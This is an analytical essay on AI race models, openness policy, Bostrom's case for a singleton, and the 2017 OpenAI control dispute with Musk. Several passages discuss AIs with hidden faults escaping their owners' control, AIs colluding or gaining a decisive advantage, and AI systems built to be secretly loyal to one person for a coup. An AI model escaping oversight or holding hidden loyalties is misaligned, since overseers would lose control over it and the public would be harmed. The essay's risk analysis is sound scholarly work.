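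In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already built a mathematical model of teams that trade safety for speed. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

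When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is simple:

Leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, it follows from the choice that the second team faces. Call the lead *d* and the leader's safety *s*.

1. If the follower stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader's AI works, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then just under *s* − *d*.
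3. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* greater than *d*/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

The follower could force the leader below this level only by committing to so little safety that winning would be worse for it than losing.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
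|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

Halving the lead raises the risk from 40% to 70%, and halving the enmity brings it back to 40%. So if sharing algorithms halves the lead, sharing the benefits can offset the added risk, provided that each team comes to value a rival's success half as much as its own.

This gives some support to the common good principle as a safety measure. Bostrom thinks early openness might lead developers to expect a share of the gains, if it established a custom or commitment that was hard to abandon. But money may not be enough, because some objections are about values. Musk objected to what he saw as the philosophy of Google's DeepMind, and a share of Google's profits would probably not have made him much happier about it winning.

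More competitors raise the risk of disaster because the two best teams are usually closer together. Suppose that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1 and that enmity is 1. With two teams, the average lead is one third and the overall risk of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the average lead is one sixth and the risk is 83%. Openness could therefore raise the risk by bringing in new teams as well as by helping existing ones catch up.

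Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can also increase the risk. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2 face no risk if neither knows even its own capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both. Teams that don't know how close the race is have less reason to cut corners on safety. When enmity is low, however, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

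None of these percentages is a forecast, since the model has no units for measuring OpenAI's lead over Google. Several of its assumptions also make racing look attractive. Extra safety always slows a team down, and the team that finishes second never gets another chance. Each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. At an enmity of 1, a rival building a safe AI is as bad for a team as everyone dying, which few people would agree with if they thought about it calmly.

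### What happens when disaster is worse than losing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this last assumption. In their model, two states can each pause, which removes the risk from their own AI, or race, which leaves a 15% chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss of control is worth −*C*, where *C* can be greater than 1.

Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a small advantage in speed matters a lot. The model's formulas then give three ranges:

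- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, both pause whatever they expect.

In the middle range the obstacle is a lack of trust, which diplomacy and inspections could overcome. Roussel and colleagues still find that mutual racing is most likely when the states are nearly level, which is consistent with Bostrom's worry about close competition. A wider gap is also a problem, because the leader may pause while the state behind it keeps racing.

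Other authors disagree about how much a shared danger restrains rivals. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision because both sides would suffer it. In Roussel and colleagues' analysis, it does not cancel out, because a state that pauses makes its own victory safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and conclude that it is not in a country's own interest. Restraint therefore depends largely on whether governments and companies believe that slowing down would lower the danger.

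### Rivals that can watch and respond

In the 2013 model the teams move once, but real companies can change their plans when a competitor speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

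The firms race if the danger is low enough, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can hold back without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome is possible. Even when two firms are level, both can pause while safety catches up, provided they have not already gone too far beyond it and each can see what the other is doing.

If a firm can keep a new system secret until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking the pause becomes more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their model, information is dangerous because teams use it to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information also lets a team notice when its rival stops being careful. That assumption seems closer to an industry in which companies release new systems every few months, although a very fast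 takeoff might leave no time to respond.

### More competitors, and one that slows down

Newer work mostly confirms that adding competitors is dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed and less on safety. Once there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

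Shared code also makes firms' technologies more alike, which may be a problem. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as this similarity grows. They also describe an opposing effect, in which a firm may delay its own system to learn from its rivals' experience.

It is less clear whether one careful company can slow the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a believable commitment to go slower can lead rivals to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much smaller benefit. In his main example, three racing laboratories each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three follow a rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they do almost none of this research and the risk falls to 6%. If only one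 follows the rule, the other two cut this research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 57%.

Gan took the 75% from someone else's scenario and chose other numbers for illustration, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But even a very careful OpenAI could not have made the race safe by itself if its rivals responded as they do in his model.

### Publishing everything at once

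Gan also has a result that seems to contradict Bostrom's. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about AI capabilities, none can get ahead, so there is no prize for going faster. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so each laboratory considers all of the added danger rather than only its own part. In the three-laboratory example, they voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule. The period from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts then lasts 69 months instead of 18.

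Bostrom argues that openness narrows the leader's advantage but that any team can still take the last step in private, whereas in Gan's ideal case private steps are impossible. Gan lists several ways real publication falls short of this ideal: a delay gives the publisher a head start, some research stays secret, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. OpenAI's 2015 plan also allowed private steps, since Altman said that anyone could adapt its work without sharing the result. A policy that one company adopts on its own therefore looks much more like Bostrom's case than Gan's.

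### Evidence from people playing the game

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simple version in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, the unsafe choice also had a higher payoff in every round, 2.4 against 1.0 if the opponent was safe and 2.0 against 0.6 if not. But choosing unsafe development raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

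The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. When they looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players also tended to take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead, as one would expect if being ahead makes it easier to be careful.

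This supports Bostrom's argument only weakly. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers had not planned to test it. Also, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people would act if their carelessness could kill everyone else.

### Help from outside researchers

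Openness might also make AI safer by letting more people study it. Outsiders could improve an AI's performance as well as its safety, but Bostrom gives two reasons to expect safety to gain more. Developers get clearer feedback about performance than about safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about whether their system is safe. Outsiders are also less likely to share their wishful thinking. He compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more contagious, in which epidemiologists gave an outside view of the flu researchers' work.

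The other reason is that outside researchers and their funders may care more than companies do about the public benefit. Everyone benefits from safer AI, whoever pays for the research, so a company has less incentive to work on safety than on a better product.

A small change to the 2013 model shows how useful this help could be. If outside researchers found a way to halve the speed lost for each unit of safety, the follower would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, so the leader could be twice as safe, up to the maximum. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the risk would fall from 70% to 40%, the same as if the enmity were halved.

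Companies might use some of the gain from outside safety research to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept the same pace. But they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Most of the benefit remains, but outside research does not remove the pressure to race.

Bostrom allows one exception, for a group that is unusually altruistic and careful, because opening its work to outsiders could bring in people who care less about safety. He adds that most groups will probably think they fit this description, whether or not they do.

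## Bostrom on openness and who ends up with power

OpenAI's founders defended openness mainly as a way to keep any one group from controlling advanced AI. Bostrom accepts this part of their argument. If many developers have the same algorithms, any one of them is less likely to get far enough ahead to keep the benefits for itself, and many people's preferences are more likely to shape the future.

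The value of a close race depends on who would otherwise win and what they would do with their power. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has more reason to want one, because it raises the chance that everyone gets at least a small share of the gains.

However, Bostrom thinks the closer race probably makes the political problem worse on balance for anyone whose main aim is to avoid a permanent catastrophe. It lowers the chance of capture by a small group, but it also lowers the chance of a singleton, and he thinks the lack of one might be catastrophic.

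### Why a singleton might be worth having

A singleton need not serve a small group, since the single agency at the top could be an elected world government. A small group could also control the future without forming a singleton, for example if two dictators divided the world between them. Someone can therefore fear rule by a few technology executives and still want a singleton.

One reason Bostrom gives for wanting a single global authority is that some future weapon may be cheap to make and nearly impossible to defend against. He imagines a microorganism that anyone could engineer at low cost and that would devastate the natural environment, while protection would remain far too expensive. In a world with many independent powers, he expects somebody to release it eventually, perhaps by accident, in a war, during a blackmail attempt or out of a wish to end the world. Biology may not favor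 the attacker in this way, but cyberwarfare, drones, nanotechnology or something not yet imagined might.

Suppose that each power with access to the organism has a 1% chance of releasing it in any year, independently of the others. With 100 such powers, the chance of a release is 63% in the first year. With five, it is 5% in the first year but about 40% over ten years. Having fewer powers makes an early release less likely, but the cumulative risk keeps rising until they find a way to stop one another. Bostrom thinks this may be easier if only a few of them have advanced AI to begin with.

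Whether attackers will have such an advantage is an open question. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) and other companies defended open-weight models, which are trained models that developers publish for anyone to download and run. Their open letter argued that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers' AI. This is a good argument about software, where a defender can use the same AI to find and fix a flaw, but it is weaker for biology. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, which generally favors open source, points out that human bodies remain about equally vulnerable however much the defenses around them improve.

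Bostrom's other reason concerns digital workers, meaning AI programs that do paid work and may have experiences of their own. If running one costs $1 an hour in electricity and hardware and it earns $20, its owner will make more copies, and so will everyone else, until competition pushes the earnings down to about $1. Each copy then has to work as hard as it can to cover its costs, and an owner who gave the programs an easier life would lose money.

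A country could pass laws to protect digital workers, but software can move abroad much more easily than people, so the work would go wherever the rules were weakest. A singleton could set one rule for everyone. Without one, the most competitive programs would spread, and Bostrom sees no reason to expect these to also be the happiest or the most valuable. This argument is much weaker if digital workers feel nothing. It also depends on the singleton caring about them, since a selfish one could exploit them on an even larger scale.

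### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

The founders hoped that many AIs of similar strength would keep any bad one in check. Bostrom considers a version of this idea in which the bad AI has escaped its owner's control and other AIs, still under human control, restrain it. He doubts this would work, even leaving aside weapons and digital workers.

His most practical objection is that AIs built from the same code may share the same flaw. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs each have a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would make them escape control. If the faults are independent, the chance that a majority of the ten have one is about 0.015%. If all ten are copies of one program, it is 10%. Open release was supposed to create many AIs, but it also makes them more likely to share code, because laboratories can build on a common code base instead of inventing their own.

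Even AIs with different designs might not side with people. Bostrom notes that many humans competed with one another in prehistory, and their rivalry did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Advanced AIs might also be able to make agreements with one another by means that people lack. They could also cause harm without any agreement. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, interactions between fairly simple trading programs helped make American share prices fall sharply within minutes, and AIs that plan and bargain could produce stranger failures.

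A balance among AIs could also end if one AI, or a coalition, made a discovery that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, because the others could then no longer restrain it. If the collapse were permanent, the temporary protection that the balance had given people would be of limited use.

If having many AIs did help, it might be better for a single developer to build them all, since that developer could make them equally strong. But one developer's AIs would probably be similar and so might share flaws. Openness brings in more developers but also makes their designs more alike, and Bostrom cannot tell which effect is larger.

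Bostrom does describe assumptions under which the founders' plan would work. In this scenario, AIs of the same design are safe together as long as they have different goals. Separate owners would give their AIs different goals, whereas a single owner would have little reason to build an AI that worked against the owner's interests. The AIs might then compete for human customers and investors, much as companies do.

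Companies, however, compete under laws that a state enforces. For a world where no state is strong enough to discipline the AIs, Bostrom suggests a less attractive comparison with seventeenth-century Europe. The AIs would be the great powers, and human populations would be the small principalities, each hoping to ally itself with the winning side.

### Whether openness favors governments or small groups

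Openness may also change who becomes dominant, if anyone does. Developers who share their algorithms still differ in computing power. In 2017, Bostrom considered computing power fairly widely distributed, easy to buy and possible for governments to control. He thought a single company was more likely to discover a crucial algorithm than to acquire most of the world's computers. If hardware is the constraint, openness therefore tends to leave influence with those who already have money and political power, including governments and, to a lesser extent, ordinary people. Some people may prefer this to rule by a laboratory that happened to find the right algorithm, though Bostrom does not say it is the best outcome.

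If computers are plentiful and the missing ingredient is an idea, openness could instead help very small groups. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. An AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The chance of success within *y* years is then:

- (1 − e^(−*ry*))^*k* for a lone researcher
- (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k* for a group of *n* researchers who share their findings with each other

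Suppose *r* is 0.01, so that a lone researcher would need 100 years on average to find a particular idea. The table compares that researcher with a group of 100 after ten years.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of 100 succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 99.995% | 10.5 times |
| 2 | 0.91% | 99.99% | 110 times |
| 3 | 0.086% | 99.99% | 1,160 times |

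When everyone works in secret, each project has to find all three ideas by itself, and the large group's advantage multiplies with each one. If researchers have already published two of the three, each project has only one left to find, and the advantage shrinks from about 1,160 times to 10.5 times.

The group is still far ahead of any particular individual, but there may be many individuals. Suppose 1,000 people working alone compete with the group of 100. If three ideas are missing and nobody shares, the chance that one of the individuals finishes before the group is about 1.4%. If only one idea is missing, the chance is 91%, which is the individuals' share of all the researchers. Bostrom's "guy in a garage" therefore becomes a serious contender when thousands of people like him have access to the same nearly complete method.

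Bostrom did not know whether hardware or ideas would be scarce, so he could not say which way openness would shift power. Hardware has since turned out to matter a great deal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly of five companies, created by the cost of the computing power that the most advanced models need, and notes that only a few countries have companies able to train them. This concentration makes the lone inventor less likely to win and weakens Bostrom's assumption that computing power is widely distributed, although there are still five companies rather than one. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that a lack of computing power keeps influence concentrated even when the code or the models are open.

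In August 2026 Scott Alexander reconsidered his early criticism of OpenAI in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who obtained one could become a leading laboratory. People who download an open-weight model today can use it but mostly cannot improve on it, and he estimated that the best open models were about six months behind the best closed ones. He was now neutral about open weights; he still expected criminals to misuse them, but thought governments would step in after the first modest disaster.

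That expectation fails if the first disaster is very large. A government would also have trouble undoing a release, since even the companies behind the open letter concede that developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

### Critics who fear concentrated power more

Several recent writers put more weight on the danger that Bostrom and the founders agreed about. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could replace them with systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could also build systems that are secretly loyal to him or her, and use them to design the next generation with the same hidden loyalty, until some of them controlled a country's weapons. Or a few people could keep the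 best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

Davidson and his colleagues argue that if everyone had those capabilities, people could still keep one another in check. This is close to what Altman said in 2015, but they don't recommend publishing everything. They would share AI that gives strategic advice widely, offer hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and put military AI under several government bodies. They would also make AI that can do AI research available to employees and outside auditors, so that they can look for hidden loyalties. Above all, they want to avoid leaving a dangerous capability in the hands of one person or small group.

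They also oppose merging the leading laboratories into a single national project unless other risks make it necessary. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have the skill to check its systems, whereas several projects of similar strength could have their AIs monitor one another. Such monitoring avoids part of Bostrom's objection, because AIs developed independently are less likely to share a flaw than copies of one public program. The argument therefore supports having several developers, but not giving them all the same code.

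Power could also shift without a plot if a government came to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations and gradually lost the ability to overrule it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises this possibility about systems that companies use internally without telling anyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company or country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, and that in the extreme case one person could end up with almost all power.

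Other critics argue that closed AI harms people outside the leading companies even if nobody seizes a government. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but still thinks it is a mistake to let a handful of private companies decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what the rest of society may see. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the digital services they use.

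The signatories of the 2026 open letter also argue on safety grounds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on very few of them creates single points of failure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the passage. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed too, although most of their models are closed.

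Bostrom can answer some of this within his framework. He never denied that a small group might take control of the future, and much of what Davidson and his colleagues propose is a kind of openness he favors. They want AI projects to disclose what their systems can do, who uses them and which rules they follow, and projects can do all of this without publishing their code. They also share his worry about controlling AI, since someone who relied on AI to seize power could later lose that power to the AI.

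His framework is less helpful for understanding what happens inside a project. He mostly treats each developer as a single actor, but control of a laboratory could pass within days from a good board to the chief executive alone if AI has replaced the employees who would have objected. Keeping technical secrets from outsiders makes such a change harder to notice.

Bostrom also does not estimate how likely a singleton is to be good. Secrecy about code makes every kind of singleton more likely, including a permanent tyranny, which would itself be the sort of catastrophe he wants to avoid. His negative verdict therefore depends on whether a divided world is more likely to destroy itself than a singleton is to become a lasting tyranny, and he does not compare those risks. The work on coups makes the risk of tyranny look larger than it did in 2017, though nobody has a reliable estimate of either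 risk.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that neither concentrated nor widespread access to AI is safe in itself, and that anyone on either side who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain why the usual ways of correcting abuse would fail. Davidson and his colleagues' explanation is that AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate has stopped coups in the past. Critics of a few companies' market power have not yet shown that any resulting disempowerment would be permanent.

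### Why temporary openness is not a promise to share

A laboratory might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by being open early and closed later. Bostrom argues that if advanced AI is still far away, whatever the laboratory publishes now would probably have spread by the final stage anyway. Early publication would then speed up useful research without making the final stage of the race more competitive. Sutskever had privately recommended a similar policy to OpenAI's other founders in January 2016.

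One of the main reasons for openness was to assure others that they would share in the benefits. But if the laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes, Bostrom writes, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

A rival deciding how much risk to take wants to know what it will get if the other laboratory wins. It can learn very little from that laboratory's current publications, because even a selfish laboratory would publish at this stage, when publishing has few drawbacks and helps with hiring. The rival has to assume that the laboratory may stop publishing just when its work becomes valuable, so the rival has as much reason to race as before.

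Openness could reassure the rival only if a strong custom or a binding commitment kept the laboratory from withdrawing it. But a laboratory that must keep publishing until the end also gives up the lead that might have let it pause.

Bostrom also notes that a laboratory that starts open gives up a valuable option if it is easier to go from closed to open than the reverse. That condition holds for any single discovery, since a laboratory cannot make a published result secret again.

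Even a binding promise would be hard to enforce. Krakovna, replying to Bostrom in August 2016, observed that outsiders can rarely tell how much of its technical work a company shares. She still wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what to publish, because she saw little harm in stating what others should expect.

### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

Because a developer can publish some things without revealing others, Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately.

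| What a developer shares | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, probably harmful close to advanced AI | Faster progress now, but a closer race and less room to pause later |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if sharing them does not reveal too much else | Outsiders can find mistakes and contribute better methods |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
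| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and helps projects whose aims many people support |

He regards data much like code, with the added problem of users' privacy, though many data sets are useful for only one application.

Bostrom's verdict on openness about capabilities is mixed partly because of how governments might respond. If a government can see how far a project has come, it knows when to take control. Publishing code makes government control harder, because it spreads AI across many developers and countries and leaves less for any one government to seize. Whether government control would be an improvement depends on who would otherwise be in charge.

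People also disagree about who should hear such news. Some would rather inform a small circle of experts, because they fear a public debate would turn out like Europe's over genetically modified crops. Others think the matter is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. Bostrom leans toward thinking that letting more people see what was coming would help with the political problem.

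He also suggests ways to give rivals a stake in one another's success without publishing any code. Companies could own stock in each other, run joint research ventures, pledge to collaborate, or endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve only the common good. If two laboratories each owned 30% of the other, the loser of the race would still receive 30% of the winner's profits. A neutral third party trusted by both sides could monitor their progress, help them coordinate at critical moments and settle disputes. OpenAI's Charter, published a year after Bostrom's article, includes a pledge to collaborate.

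Pledges raise the same question of credibility as openness does, but shareholders have legal rights. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, develops the idea of shared ownership much further. He proposes that people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, should be able to buy shares in the companies building AGI, perhaps with a cap of 20% per country. A government that expected to profit from the success of American companies would have somewhat less reason to race against them or sabotage them. He admits that this would not currently be enough to make rival countries give up their own programs.

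Foreign investors would still have to trust the American government not to seize the company or force them to sell. Bostrom suggests protecting these investors through laws and treaties, and by placing data centers in several countries. Under a more unusual safeguard, a group of countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the company's data centers would stop working if enough of those countries withheld their approval.

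Shared ownership would not distribute power equally, since the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom answers that a project owned by the US government would exclude about 96% of the world's population altogether. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. Competition should benefit customers if AGI is much like earlier technologies, but close competitors are a danger if the leading company may need to stop and work on safety.

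## The 2017 dispute over control and the drafting of the Charter

Bostrom wrote mostly about which project would win and what it would owe everyone else, and said much less about who within the winning project would control it. OpenAI's founders had to face that question in 2017. They had started OpenAI because they feared that Google would end up with AGI, and as they planned to overtake Google, two of them began to fear that Elon Musk would end up with it.

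### Why the founders wanted a company

The founders needed money for computers. In early 2016 Sutskever had thought that ideas mattered more than large clusters. By the summer of 2017, according to emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he was telling Musk that a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before just to compete, because researchers had learned to combine hundreds of processors in one experiment. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible and exponentially more spending each year after that. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware, which was still up to ten times the $1 billion the founders had announced in 2015.

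Even that figure turned out to be low. Brockman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's annual spending on computing had risen from $30 million in 2017 to $50 billion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI President Claims Elon Musk Physically Threatened Him*. Some of the $50 billion presumably pays for serving customers, which Sutskever was not counting.

Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a startup OpenAI was thinking of buying. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". In 2015 the founders had hoped for many AIs of similar strength. A laboratory with an overwhelming advantage would be much closer to the dominant project they had warned about, so who ran it mattered a great deal.

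By mid-July, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that a nonprofit was still the right structure. On July 21 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018, and later become a government project, though he put question marks by the timing of that last step. On August 11 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was time for the next step, and called the win "the triggering event".

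### Musk's terms

According to DW, Altman testified that Musk first suggested taking 90% of the equity and later asked for less, but always for a majority. Local News Matters reported that Brockman and Sutskever proposed a bare majority for Musk and 11% for each of themselves. In early September, messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. According to OpenAI, Musk said on one call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

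Brockman and Sutskever worried more about how long Musk's control would last. On August 28 Zilis sent Musk seven questions that they wanted to settle. Their one firm requirement, she wrote, seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Her notes suggest that they would have accepted Musk having nearly full control for two or three years, if he put in enough time and there was a guarantee that power would be distributed afterward. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

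The talks continued anyway. In an email to Sutskever on September 13, Musk proposed a board made up as follows:

- Investors in the first funding round would appoint four directors. Musk would hold a large majority of that round, so the choice would be his.
- Holders of common stock would elect three, who would at first be Brockman, Sutskever and Altman.
- New lead investors and independent directors would fill the other seats, until the board had 12 members, or probably 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

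Musk would have four of the 16 seats, which he called 25% influence and described as the least he would be comfortable with. He and his three co-founders would together have seven votes, or 44%, so the other directors could outvote them even if they all voted together. Musk thought this was fair, writing that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

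The 25% applied only once the board reached its full size. Musk also wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. That change depended on new directors joining, and his proposal required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new one.

| Directors on the board | Share of seats for Musk's four | Votes needed to add a director |
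|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 |
| 9 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 |

Any two directors could therefore keep a newcomer out. If Musk filled his four seats while the board had seven members, his appointees could reject every candidate and keep their majority indefinitely. They could also protect one another from removal, however large the board became, because removing a director required the same near-unanimous vote. The other founders could have blocked candidates too, but a deadlock at seven members would have left Musk's side in charge. He would also have owned most of the shares, and he wanted to be chief executive.

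These were informal terms in an email from someone who described himself as "super tired", and lawyers might have closed the gap. Musk thought the issue was probably moot because, in his experience, good directors are reasonable and a single vote almost never decides anything. But Brockman and Sutskever wanted protection in case he changed his mind about giving up control, and then it would matter a great deal who could block a vote.

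Musk was already preparing the new company. In mid-September, he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment when they realized they had made a mistake. They had never seriously considered what control of OpenAI would mean for the world if it succeeded, because thinking about success had seemed "so hubristic".

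They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but during the negotiation he had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They feared he would decide to keep control once the company made real progress toward AGI.

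They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, and they shared that worry. They therefore argued that it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, especially since they could build a different one.

This argument holds even if Musk was sincere about his intentions. He might have changed his mind as AGI approached, like the leader in Bostrom's argument who becomes less willing to share near the end of the race. Sutskever and Brockman wanted a structure that would still work if that happened.

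Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. A small laboratory may collapse if its best researchers leave, but one close to AGI can replace them with other researchers, or eventually with AI. Davidson and his colleagues later warned that people in whole countries could lose their leverage in the same way.

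Sutskever and Brockman also criticized themselves. They had not pressed Musk about control earlier because they expected to make money in two or three years and thought their equity was good enough. They still wanted to work with him, and offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire.

They also could not fully trust Altman's judgment because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they asked whether AGI was his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Yet they praised him for insisting on the importance of long-term control of AGI when they had been ready to ignore the issue, and said that the nonprofit had worked because he and Musk balanced each other. They described no structure that would restrain Altman if Musk left.

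Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool giving them free funding to create a startup. The court copy published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* also contains a second message, sent within the hour, in which Musk added that his earlier offer no longer stood. Altman answered the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

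### What each side said later

At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that Musk had promised to give up control over time but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When his co-founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while in control, he said he might pass it on to his children. Gold and Delouya reported that Altman also told the court he had worked with many startups and rarely saw leaders give up power over a successful company.

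In testimony covered by Piedmont Exedra, Brockman recalled Musk saying that Hassabis should not be allowed to become the "Dictator of AGI", and told the jury that he felt the same way about Musk. He described an August 2017 meeting where Musk became so angry over control and equity that Brockman thought Musk would hit him.

Musk presented himself as a donor whom the others had exploited. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports his testimony that he had given OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding", which the others used to create an $800 billion company. He had used almost the same words in his reply of September 2017. His lawyers argued in a court filing that he had insisted that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI's lawyer accused him of using his money to bully the others and said he had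 stopped his $5 million quarterly donations in the middle of the talks.

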